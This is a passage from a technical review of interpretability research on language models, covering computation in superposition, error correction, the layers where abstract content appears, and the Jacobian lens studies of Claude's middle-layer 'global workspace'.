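Even a layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable if the layer is wide enough. Hänni and colleagues take this as a warning about probes, because a probe could find "in French and about cooking" in a model that never uses that combination.

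### The cost of specifying what to compute

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied how large a network must be to compute a particular list of m′ ANDs when the inputs and outputs are both in superposition. They proved that it needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters. A network with n neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

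The proof counts how many different lists the weights can specify. Weights that take up B bits have at most 2^B settings, and each setting computes one list. There are at least m′! ordered lists of m′ different ANDs, so

B ≥ log₂(m′!) ≈ m′ × log₂(m′/e)

If the network has a fixed number of n × n matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, B is proportional to n², which gives the bound on the number of neurons.

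At the width of Llama-3.1-8B, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 16-bit weights holds 268 million bits, which can specify at most about 12 million ANDs. The same width has room for about 6 × 10^17 directions with overlaps below 0.2. The number of directions grows exponentially with width, while the number of computable features grows only about quadratically. Random directions suffice for storage, but the weights have to specify which inputs each new feature depends on. Adler and Shavit's bound also applies to a network that only moves features to one another's directions, so the limit doesn't come from the logic of AND.

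The argument works for any architecture and activation function, and it can allow for errors. If a network may be wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, two lists whose answers differ on more than a fraction 2ε of inputs still need different weights. The argument treats the order of the outputs as part of the task, though that order may not matter in a real model. Without a fixed order and with errors allowed, Adler and Shavit can only show that the weights need on the order of m′ bits, which still limits n neurons to about n² features.

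The bound is consistent with the first theorem of Hänni and colleagues, in which the number of neurons grows only as a power of log m. Computing all pairs is a single task, so the weights don't have to specify a list. The vectors that read the result select the pairs later, and Hänni and colleagues don't count those vectors as part of the network.

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that nearly reaches their limit, with on the order of √m′ × log m′ neurons and a constant number of layers. Each input feature has a code, which is a random set of neurons that are active when the feature is on. The network computes the ANDs in three steps:

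1. It estimates each input by averaging the neurons in its code.
2. It adds the two inputs of each AND into a channel, which is another random set of neurons, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU.
3. It averages over each channel, writes the result in a new code and removes small errors with a threshold.

Averaging and writing a code are both linear, so Adler and Shavit multiply their matrices together in advance. The network then never has to store more than n numbers, whereas computing the averages separately would take one number per feature. Channels work well for inputs that appear in at most m′^(1/4) of the ANDs. Inputs that appear in more ANDs than that need other methods, including reusable codes like the groups of Hänni and colleagues.

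This network makes no errors with two active inputs, but handling v active inputs multiplies the number of neurons it needs by a factor on the order of v × 2^v × log m. For 25 active inputs, roughly the number of Jacobian-lens directions active at once in middle-layer activations, 2^v alone is about 34 million. Language models are therefore unlikely to use this exact construction.

### How errors grow from layer to layer

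When one layer's output is the next layer's input, interference can grow exponentially with depth. If each layer tripled the error, an error of 0.01 would reach 0.81 after four layers, and we could no longer tell whether a feature was on or off.

A nonlinear function can remove small errors if it is flat around the correct values. For example,

g(x) = ReLU(2x − 1/2) − ReLU(2x − 3/2)

turns everything below 1/4 into 0 and everything above 3/4 into 1. A layer with fewer neurons than features can't apply this to each feature separately. Adler and Shavit apply thresholds to the neurons instead, whose values would be whole numbers without interference. Their network is wide enough to keep the error in each neuron below 1/4.

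Hänni and colleagues add an error-correction layer after every layer that computes ANDs. This lets a deep network of width d handle about d^1.5 features at each step, again leaving out logarithmic factors. That would be about 262,000 features for a width of 4,096. But correction takes up half the layers, so a 32-layer network could perform only 16 such steps in sequence.

Thresholds suit features that are either on or off. If the difference between strengths of 0.2 and 0.3 matters, a threshold that removes errors of that size also removes the information. *Circuits in superposition* extends the theory beyond on/off features by fitting many small networks, each with its own task, into one larger network. Its authors later corrected some of the mathematics but say the main ideas hold.

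### What small trained networks learn

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Braun and colleagues introduced an early test, the compressed-computation model, in 2025. It has 50 neurons and must compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, only a few of which are active at once. A network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have a mean squared error of 0.0833 per feature. The trained model had a lower error, so it seemed to be computing in superposition.

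Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) found a different explanation in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The model stored its inputs as random directions that overlapped slightly, and a residual connection carried the resulting interference to the output, so the neurons could lower the loss by cancelling some of that interference. In effect, the training target was ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes different inputs. The advantage grew with the size of M, up to a point, and disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero. A model trained with M returned to the loss of the simple solution after further training without M.

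Heimersheim, who worked on that study, later got the effect with Ferreira da Silva by removing the residual connection and training on the fourth power of the error instead of its square (*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, 2026). An error of 1 adds as much to the squared loss as a hundred errors of 0.1, but as much to the fourth-power loss as ten thousand of them, so the fourth power penalizes ignoring half the features much more heavily. The network trained on squared error still ignored half of them, while the one trained on the fourth power learned all 100 about equally well. The simple solution's loss was 28 times as high as that network's.

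The weights of the network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim studied resemble the constructions of Hänni and colleagues. Each feature activates a set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of these sets. To test whether the sets identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produced and placed them on another feature's neurons. The network's largest output was then always the one for the second feature. They also replaced all the weights with values from a formula that uses only the sets and three numbers, which raised the loss by just 13 percent. Because of interference, the network outputs only about 81 percent of the correct value for an active feature.

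Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found a similar contrast in 400 small networks with up to 400 neurons. Interference under the best linear readout was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum after training on squared error, and within 0.02 percent of the minimum after training on the fourth power of the error. But random directions come about as close to the minimum, so the second result isn't evidence that training found a clever arrangement.

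Language models minimise a different loss, cross-entropy, which penalises low probabilities for the correct next token. The network in Gibson's *neural networks learn bloom filters* (2026) had a closely related loss. It received a few tokens from a large vocabulary and had to give them equal probability and all other tokens none. It learned a random-looking code for each token, and its hidden layer marked every neuron in the code of at least one input token. A token got a high score if its whole code was marked. A Bloom filter, a data structure that never misses an item in a set but occasionally accepts one that isn't there, works the same way. Most of the network's answers were almost exactly right, and a few included a wrong token. Gibson notes that there is no evidence that language models do this.

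Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute all pairwise ANDs and found dense circuits, unlike the sparse ones of Hänni and colleagues. However, Adler and Shavit report that their channels appeared in the small networks trained for a follow-up paper, *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025).

The post *computation in superposition* describes a network with six neurons that was trained to recognise the names of eight athletes. In the solution designed beforehand, each neuron responds to four athletes and each athlete activates three neurons. A couple of the trained neurons worked this way. Others used a shortcut that gives matching first and last names opposite scores, such as +2 for "Peyton" and −2 for "Manning", so that only wrong combinations have a nonzero total. Two neurons can recognise any number of names this way, as long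 as no first or last name appears twice. But their output doesn't show which athlete it is, so a model that has to recall facts about the person would need another way to identify them.

### Signs of error correction in language models

Full language models are harder to test because nobody has a complete list of their features. But if they compute in superposition, they should correct errors in a way that preserves features and suppresses interference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for this in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights (*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, 2026). They pushed an activation in an early layer towards a chosen direction and measured the change near the top of the network. Small pushes had little effect, as expected if the models correct errors.

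They then compared pushes along single directions with pushes along mixtures of two. Let a and b be the parts of a push along each direction, and let a₀ and b₀ be the pushes that produce a set amount of change on their own. They fitted the mixtures that produced the same change with

(a/a₀)^p + (b/b₀)^p = 1

Mixtures work as well as single directions when p is 2, but need a stronger push when p is larger. The need for a stronger push suggests that the model treats the single directions as special. With p = 2, the model could not favour more directions than the stream has dimensions, so error correction for features in superposition requires p above 2.

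The table shows the median p for Gemma-2-9B and how much stronger an even mixture has to be when the two directions are equally sensitive.

| Type of direction | Median p | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| SAE features | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Directions chosen for their large effect | 2.16 | 2.6% |
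| Differences between random prompts | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random directions | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Directions of greatest variation | 1.97 | −0.5% |

The result for matched prompts held in all six models, but the effect is small. It may be larger for the models' true features, which these directions only approximate. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, but moderately misaligning the test directions lowered it to between 2.3 and 2.6.

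Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that models may resist small pushes for other reasons. For instance, they may return any unusual activation to its normal range without treating features individually. In preliminary experiments, some directions with a high p didn't behave like features at all.

Error correction would also be only indirect evidence of computation in superposition. A direct demonstration would have to identify more computed features than neurons in a layer and show how the neurons jointly compute them. Hänni and colleagues cite Gurnee and colleagues' finding that language models represent some two-word phrases with small sets of neurons rather than single neurons. But the recent studies in which most neurons had one main function suggest that such sharing may be limited. The test that swapped activations between features could help settle this, but researchers would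 first have to identify which of a language model's neurons contribute to each feature.

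## Where in the depth of the network abstract content appears

Researchers can test at which layers a language model's activations become abstract without having a full list of its features. Content is abstract if its representation stays roughly the same when the surface of the text changes, such as when a sentence is translated. A probe or later layer that learned to read the representation in one setting should also be able to read it in another.

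Most studies find abstract content mainly in the middle layers, but they use different measures and so may be describing different properties of the activations. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) lists measures based on probe accuracy, similarity scores between layers, blocks of layers, and geometric quantities such as curvature.

### Translations, new vocabularies and pictures

In 2024, Wendler and colleagues, among others, found that multilingual models represent a sentence and its translations most similarly in the middle layers, and that processing is more language-specific near the input and output. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study in which the similarity between representations of different languages grew until about three quarters of the way through the network and then declined.

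*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains this by assuming that language is a hierarchy whose abstract upper levels are the same in every language. To test the idea, the researchers made up pairs of languages. Each sentence starts as one symbol, and rules replace every symbol with two in each round, so after four rounds the sentence has 16 tokens. The two languages in a pair share the rules for the upper levels but have their own rules and symbols for the lower ones. Expanding the same upper levels in both languages gives a sentence and its translation.

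The best way to predict the next token is to work up the tree, inferring the higher symbols from the tokens so far, and then work back down to the next token. For these languages, that takes seven steps in sequence. If a network performs one step per layer, its middle layers reach the symbols that both languages share.

Eight-layer transformers trained on these languages followed this pattern. Doshi and colleagues found each sentence's nearest neighbour in one language, then checked how close the translations of those two sentences were in the other. The match was best in the middle layers but never perfect, because the network still needs low-level details to predict a token. OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, gave similar results for English and Polish.

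Two languages can have the same pattern of neighbours and still use different directions. A layer that had learned to read a feature in English would then fail to read it in Polish, and the model would need a separate direction for each language. Doshi and colleagues use "alignment" for cases where the directions also match. In their experiments, the directions matched only when enough training sentences mixed the two languages. Similar middle layers are therefore weak evidence that a model saves room by sharing features between languages.

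According to the theory, if you subtract from each layer whatever a linear map can predict from the layer below, what remains should also be more similar across languages, because it is the content the layer has just computed. Doshi and colleagues confirmed this prediction in pretrained language models.

But the theory doesn't fully explain why the peak has to be in the middle. Depending on the training data, some of the transformers learned a shortcut that goes up the tree step by step and then predicts in a single step, which would put the shared symbols close to the output. Doshi and colleagues ran their main experiments in a setting where the shortcut didn't appear. They also report that grammars with more varied trees, which are closer to natural language, lead to the up-and-down method.

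In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared sequences that follow the same pattern with different words. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the pattern ABBA. The researchers trained probes to identify the pattern in one vocabulary and tested them on the other. The probes transferred best in the middle layers, which suggests that the representations there are aligned as well as similar, since a probe can detect only the directions it learned.

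Probes for the visible word became less accurate in the same layers. The probes received only what each layer added to the residual stream, so the result means that middle layers add less information about which word it is. The stream may still contain what the embedding and early layers wrote about the word.

In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) applied the same test to language models that receive image features alongside text. They asked multiple-choice questions about what an image showed and shuffled the answer letters, so that "dog" might be A for one image and B for another. In the model LLaVA-7B, activations grouped most strongly by content at layer 12, about 40 percent of the way up, where around 90 percent of an activation's nearest neighbours had the same correct class. The peak came about halfway up in two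 other models. Above the peak, the activations regrouped by answer letter, and the share of neighbours with the same correct class fell below 40 percent.

They also fine-tuned only layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA-7B on image tasks, which gave 98.9 percent of the performance of full fine-tuning. Training all the other layers instead gave 93.7 percent. In OneVision-4B the gap was only 2.4 percentage points, so the middle layers seem to be the best place to connect images with text, but not the only place that works.

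### The peak in intrinsic dimension

Another approach is to measure how many independent ways activations can vary, regardless of what they mean. This number is called the intrinsic dimension. A curve winding through a room has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a point on it can only move forwards or backwards.

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points can be estimated from the distances between neighbouring points. If points are spread evenly in n dimensions, the number within a distance r of a given point grows as rⁿ, so its 2k-th nearest neighbour is about 2^(1/n) times as far away as its k-th. This ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten and 1.01 in fifty.

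Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, applied such an estimator to five models with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They used the last-token activations from samples of 10,000 texts, each 20 tokens long. The intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten, far below the width. The estimate describes how freely activations vary around a typical one, so it doesn't imply that a vector holds only about ten features. The dictionary of possible features can be much larger than the intrinsic dimension.

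In four of the models, the dimension rose at about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, the peak came later, at layers 17 to 23. All five models had another, usually smaller, peak near the output. The dimension stayed low at every layer when the words were shuffled, and untrained models had no peak, so the peak depends on what the model has learned about language.

Probing experiments linked the peak to abstract content. Probes could detect swapped words, out-of-place words and implausibly ordered events about as well at the peak as at any other layer. Sentence length became harder to decode at the start of the peak or shortly before it. Information about which words the text contained also declined, but it tended to recover in later layers, probably because the model was preparing to produce a word.

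Models whose peak started earlier tended to predict text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's starting layer and the prediction error. The 15 data points come from only five models, each tested on three collections of text, so this is suggestive at most.

### Why other studies find low dimension in the same layers

Zhang and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension falls in the middle layers, and they interpret this as a sign of abstraction. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, also found that activations in models such as Pythia become strongly compressed halfway up, a pattern known as the compression valley. These results seem to contradict the high-dimensional peak, but the studies compared different sets of vectors:

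| Vectors compared | What the measure uses | Middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Last tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts | Distances between neighbours | High dimension |
| Successive steps of written maths solutions | Distances between neighbours | Low dimension |
| All tokens of one text, including the first | Shares of the main directions | Strong compression |

The compression valley comes largely from the first token. To measure compression, researchers stack all the vectors of a text into a matrix and calculate the share p_j of the total squared length that lies along each main direction. The entropy of these shares is

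H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

and a low value means that a few directions dominate. Suppose that a text has 100 tokens and that the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as the others. This one vector has at least 99.99 percent of the total squared length. The entropy is then at most about 0.002 bits, out of a possible 6.6, however much the other 99 vectors differ from one another.

Real models come close to this because many of them have massive activations at the first token. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) showed that these activations cause the compression valley. When they removed what the first layer's MLP adds at the first token in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of dropping to its usual 0.02.

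Cheng and colleagues used only the last token of each text, so the first token could not affect their estimate in this way. The same layer can have both a compression valley and a peak in intrinsic dimension. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that models use the compression to keep high-level content and discard the rest. Low entropy alone is poor evidence for that, since entropy would be just as low if the tokens after the first had lost no information.

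Zhang and colleagues also used the last position, so the first token doesn't explain their result. Their estimator is closely related to that of Cheng and colleagues. The models are unlikely to explain the result either, since one study included Llama-3-8B and the other Llama-3.1-8B.

The data are a more likely cause. Zhang and colleagues collected activations while models solved school maths problems from GSM8K, and the sample they describe has only ten questions. Many steps of a solution share a topic and style. If middle layers represent what a passage is about, their activations should vary much more between unrelated texts than within one solution. The same abstract content could then raise the estimate from unrelated texts and lower the one from GSM8K solutions. Measuring both kinds of data in one model would test this.

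An earlier study by Valeriani and colleagues, mostly of vision and protein models, also placed semantic content in low-dimensional layers that come after an early peak in dimension. Cheng and colleagues point out that the earlier study averaged the vectors of all tokens and used a different kind of classifier, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Which layers best predict brain activity

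Brain recordings of people listening to stories provide an independent check. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) used brain scans of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts, and electrode recordings from nine others. For each layer of a model, they fitted a linear map from the layer's activations to the brain's responses and tested the map on new recordings.

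In six language models, the layer that best predicted brain activity was 40 to 70 percent of the way up, although the last layer was always best at predicting the next word. Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better, with a rank correlation across the models of 0.88 for brain scans and 0.83 for electrode recordings. In Pythia-6.9B, the peaks in intrinsic dimension and brain prediction both developed during training and ended up at layer 12 or 13 of 32.

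High dimension doesn't seem to make a layer good at predicting brain responses. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello also gave each word random features with an intrinsic dimension above 150. With these features, the correlation between predicted and actual brain responses levelled off at about 0.04, while the best layers of trained models exceeded 0.1 with a lower dimension. They conclude that rich semantic content causes both the high dimension and the good predictions. When they fine-tuned a speech model to predict brain scans, its dimension and semantic content both increased, but they tried this with only one model.

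*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found no such link, using brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. In multilingual BERT, a 12-layer model, any two layers usually predicted activity in most brain regions about equally well. Intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 10 and didn't track how well each layer predicted brain activity. Later layers also didn't consistently match higher-level brain regions. Fixed word vectors, which ignore context, predicted brain activity at least as well overall as the model's last layer.

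The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello gave their models at least 256 tokens of context for each word. Yang and colleagues used only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, so content that builds up over a longer passage could not help. They also had about an hour and a half of listening per person and averaged the signal within 416 brain regions, while Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello predicted roughly 90,000 points per person. In the study by Yang and colleagues, GPT-2 showed little difference between layers, and Mistral-7B showed more, though only in some regions. The link between dimension and brain activity may therefore hold for larger models with long contexts but not for language models in general.

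### Which layers are most useful for other tasks

Applications such as search turn a text into a single vector, which developers usually take from the last layer. Skean and colleagues tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last one, by 2 to 16 percent on average. Picking the best of many layers after the test slightly favours the middle layers over the single last layer, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of 16 percent. Middle layers also did better in Mamba, which isn't a transformer, so attention can't be the only reason.

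Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the test with larger models and found the best layers between 25 and 75 percent of depth. The models' own next-word predictions, read with the logit lens, kept improving up to the last layer. The last layers seem to prepare a particular word, which makes their activations somewhat less useful in general. This decline doesn't appear in every task, though. When Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments, accuracy levelled off at the peak in intrinsic dimension and stayed high in later layers.

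The correctness of an answer also seems easiest to read from layers a little above the middle. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between a model's activations for correct and wrong answers to 50 questions, then used the resulting direction to choose answers to new questions. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2-2B got 66.5 percent right this way, compared with 44.4 percent when they chose the answer the model rated most probable. They report that the best layer was 56 to 70 percent of the way up in all five models tested.

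The evidence for this common depth is weaker than it seems. Armstrong and colleagues tried only depths from about 60 to 90 percent, so they could not have found a peak in the lower half. In Llama-3.2-1B, the chosen layer was the lowest they tried. Its accuracy on the test questions was 44.7 percent, but the paper also reports 53.2 percent for a layer three quarters of the way up.

Correctness directions also did badly on the transfer test. A direction learned from science questions worked on related school subjects but failed on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. In two of three models, the directions for different kinds of questions were nearly perpendicular. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that models have more information about correctness than they use in their answers. That may be true, but the comparison favours their method, which learned from 50 labelled examples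 while the baseline had none.

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, looked for the layer that contains the most information about the next token. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, to continue number sequences that wrap around at 13, as hours do at 12. They then tested it on sequences that wrap around at other numbers, reading off an answer after each layer:

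| Layer | Estimated information | Correct, wrapping at 13 | Correct, wrapping elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.26 | 0% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 73% | 57% |
| 11 | 0.33 | 100% | 43% |
| 12 | 0.15 | 100% | 41% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the layers with the most information generalise best and that the last layers memorise the training task. The table supports only part of this, because accuracy on new sequences fell mainly between layers 10 and 11, where the information estimate hardly changed. Accuracy then barely changed when the estimate dropped by more than half.

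The estimate also doesn't literally measure information. Layer 12 still produced the right answer every time for sequences that wrap at 13, so its activations fully determined those answers. The method compares distances between activations with distances between token embeddings, and the drop probably reflects a change in how the activations are arranged. In shallower versions of GPT-2 Small fine-tuned on another task, the estimate rose through the last layer, so the decline appears only when a model has enough layers.

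On a common scale, the peaks are spread over much of the network:

| What peaks | Share of depth |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension, in four of five models | About 20–60% |
| Performance on text-embedding tasks | 25–75% |
| Grouping of images by content | 40–50% |
| Prediction of brain activity | 40–70% |
| Readability of correctness | 56–70%, with the lower half untested |
| Estimated information about the next token, GPT-2 Small | 83–92% |

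The measure most closely tied to the model's output peaks in a later layer than the others, as expected if abstract content forms before the model turns it into a word.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested which layers a model needs, which probes and geometry can't show. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, they deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones without retraining. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top predictions. Changes to the middle layers did little damage, and swapping two layers did less than deleting one. Deleting the first layer, however, ruined every model's predictions.

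Lad and colleagues propose that models process text in four overlapping stages:

1. The earliest layers combine word pieces and names into units. Attention focuses on nearby tokens, and some heads specialise in joining the pieces of a long word.
2. The next layers build features that depend on context.
3. From about the middle, many neurons that each favour particular tokens jointly form a prediction.
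4. The last layers remove leftover material and settle on an output, with the help of neurons that suppress particular tokens.

For the second stage, they trained probes to tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, where the logit lens still showed great uncertainty about the next token, so the word's meaning was readable before it had much visible effect on the prediction.

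Models that process both images and text provide good evidence for the first stage. Palacios and colleagues found that three such models kept more than 90 percent of their normal performance when image features skipped the first six layers. When text skipped a few early layers, performance on language tasks fell almost to chance. Image features don't come in word pieces that need joining, so they need less processing in the early layers.

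Middle layers could do the abstract work even though deleting one has little effect. One explanation is that many layers each contribute a little, so the others can make up for a missing one. The size of the effect also depends on the text and the measure used. Lad and colleagues counted unchanged top predictions on ordinary text, where many next words are easy to guess. Zhang and colleagues used maths problems and found that removing middle layers disturbed later computation the most. In Gemma3-12B, they also ranked attention heads by how strongly each seemed to combine information rather than preserve it. Removing the heads that combined the most lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing those that mostly preserved information had the least effect.

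### The same feature at different layers

Stages describe averages over many tokens, and a single feature may not follow them. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from every layer of a model to follow each feature across layers. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers write.

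Over a large sample of text, many features were active at several layers, but at any one token a feature was often active at only one layer, which changed from token to token. The variance in a feature's layer number was about a hundred times larger across tokens than within a single token. This may be because a feature appears at, say, layer 5 when the text makes the concept obvious and layer 15 when the model has to infer it, but Lawson and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

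Part of the effect may come from the method. The autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features at each layer, so a feature that falls to 33rd place counts as inactive even if its direction is still in the stream. Directions might also change between layers, but correcting for this with the tuned lens made little difference. Features stayed active over more layers in larger models, and most of the models had under 1.5 billion weights, so the effect could be weaker in current models. Where the effect occurs, a researcher who looks for a feature at one fixed layer will miss it at many tokens.

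## The small set of shared concepts in the middle layers

Most studies of the middle layers test for properties that researchers chose in advance, such as the topic of an image or the correctness of an answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic started from the model's vocabulary instead. For every token, they looked for the direction in an activation that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. They mainly studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Typically only about 25 of these directions were active at once, but the model depended on them for many tasks that involve combining or reporting information.

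The paper's title refers to global workspace theory. According to this theory, many specialised brain systems work side by side, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a small shared workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues drew on the theory to design many of their experiments, but they take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

### The Jacobian lens

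A Jacobian is a matrix of first-order effects. Here, each entry gives the change in one coordinate of a final-layer vector per small change in one coordinate of a vector at layer l. Gurnee and colleagues computed these effects on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, for the same position and all later ones, and took the average:

J(l) = average over texts and positions t′ ≥ t of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

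The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies an activation h by this matrix, then applies the model's usual normalisation and its unembedding matrix W:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(l) h))

The J-lens outputs a ranking of all tokens. Each row of W × J(l) is a direction for one token, called that token's J-lens vector. If J(l) left every vector unchanged, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens.

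The averaging separates what a direction stands for from how the model uses it in one text. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening the direction for "spider" makes the answer "8" more likely, so the Jacobian of this prompt alone would link the direction to "8". The model uses the direction in other ways in other texts, but across these texts it makes the word "spider" more likely, and this effect survives the averaging.

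When Gurnee and colleagues applied three lenses to a two-step question, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars" and finally "red" at successively higher layers. The logit lens gave meaningless fragments in the lower half of the network. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent of the way up the network, without first showing "color" or "Mars", because it is trained to predict the model's output. The J-lens found such intermediate concepts more often than the other two on all six sets of test prompts, but it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network.

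### The J-space

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, and together they span it, so any activation is a combination of enough of them. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of at most k J-lens vectors, with no negative weights. They usually set k to 25 or less.

In three dimensions, with k = 1, the J-space would be a set of rays from the origin. With k = 2, it would also include the flat wedges between pairs of rays. Most of the three-dimensional space would still lie outside it. The part of an activation that belongs to the J-space is the point in the J-space nearest to that activation. An algorithm approximates this point by choosing vectors one at a time. Because the vectors overlap, different selections can fit the activation almost equally well.

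The J-space has no neurons or coordinates of its own. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, describe this as a difference from the brain. Their version of the theory predicts special cells with long-range connections. They consider the difference important for neuroscience but largely irrelevant to whether a machine can have a workspace.

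### Where the lens finds abstract content

Four measurements mark out a band of layers, from about 38 to 92, where the J-lens shows concepts that are neither the current word nor the next one:

| Measurement | Below the band | In the band | Above the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top tokens include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly rising | Jumps steeply |
| How sharply the ranking favours a few tokens | Hardly at all | Sharply | Less sharply |
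| How often the same token stays on top at nearby positions | About as often as chance | Well above chance | Back towards chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the J-lens vectors occupy | Small | Most | Higher still |

The band is wider than most of the peaks in other measures of abstract content, and it extends further towards the output. Its upper edge is easy to explain, since the last layers prepare the next token. The lower edge is less certain because all four measurements use the J-lens, which might miss concepts already present in the lower layers. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that the edges are more gradual in some models.

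### Persistence across positions

In the band, the lens's top token often stays the same from one position to the next. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with the result after shuffling the positions, but they don't state how many tokens a concept typically lasts. One of their later experiments gives a rough idea. When Claude read lists that changed category every 20 words, a category's words stayed near the top of the lens's ranking for the whole block, then disappeared within a few words of the next block's start. The change of category seemed to matter much more than the number of tokens since the words appeared.

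Some of this persistence may come from the lens itself. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length one,

‖J v‖ = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

Here, a is the average size of the direction's effect on the final layer. The factor ρ_τ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the effect remains after averaging over later positions. ρ_c does the same for averaging over contexts. If a direction's effect reverses at every token, averaging over an even number of positions cancels it, however large it is, while a weaker effect that stays the same remains in full.

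The formula holds for any averaged Jacobian, because the three factors multiply to ‖J v‖ by definition. Ostrow and colleagues then checked whether real models have directions that score highly on all three. They tested one middle layer in each of four open models with 2 to 14 billion weights. The leading directions of the averaged Jacobian had larger and more consistent effects than random directions, and all three factors fell steadily from the strongest direction to the weaker ones. They also trained small transformers to track several hidden variables, and the formula predicted how the lens would rank those variables.

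So the lens is better suited to finding lasting content than content that changes with every word, and its results don't show that most of what middle layers contain is lasting. But the averaging can't easily explain the whole pattern, since Gurnee and colleagues averaged the same way at every layer and found strong persistence only in the band. They also tried a version of the lens that uses only effects on the current position. Their main results hardly changed, but the comparisons they describe cover finding intermediate concepts and changing answers, so they don't show how much persistence the averaging adds.

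Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses for content that changes faster from token to token. They apply oscillating weights to the effects at successive positions, so that an effect that reverses at every token can add up instead of cancelling. In the small transformers, these lenses picked out the variables that changed at the chosen speed. However, the theory doesn't directly describe the J-space, because it covers the main directions of the averaged matrix, and each J-lens vector is a mixture of those directions.

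### Blending two words

To check the lower edge of the band without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude inputs that lay between two words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a blend of the embeddings of two countries:

(1 − α) × e_B + α × e_A

As α rose from 0 to 1, the activation in the lowest layers moved gradually from the one for country B to the one for country A. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed close to the one for country B and then switched abruptly to the one for country A. This held across 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences.

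Even with α set to balance the two countries on average, individual sentences ended up near one country or the other in the higher layers. This split was already clear halfway up the network in the J-space part of the activation, but often not yet in the rest.

Dehaene and Naccache had asked for an experiment of this kind. In the brain, information enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden, self-reinforcing burst of activity that either happens fully or not at all. In their first draft, they objected that the Anthropic team hadn't shown anything similar, but in a later addition they accept that the blending results are a step in this direction.

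The results show a change near layer 38, but a workspace is only one possible explanation. A network that corrects small errors by pulling activations towards familiar features would also turn a gradual blend into an abrupt switch. The part of the activation outside the J-space switches abruptly too, only slightly later.

### Twenty-five directions, but few separate ideas

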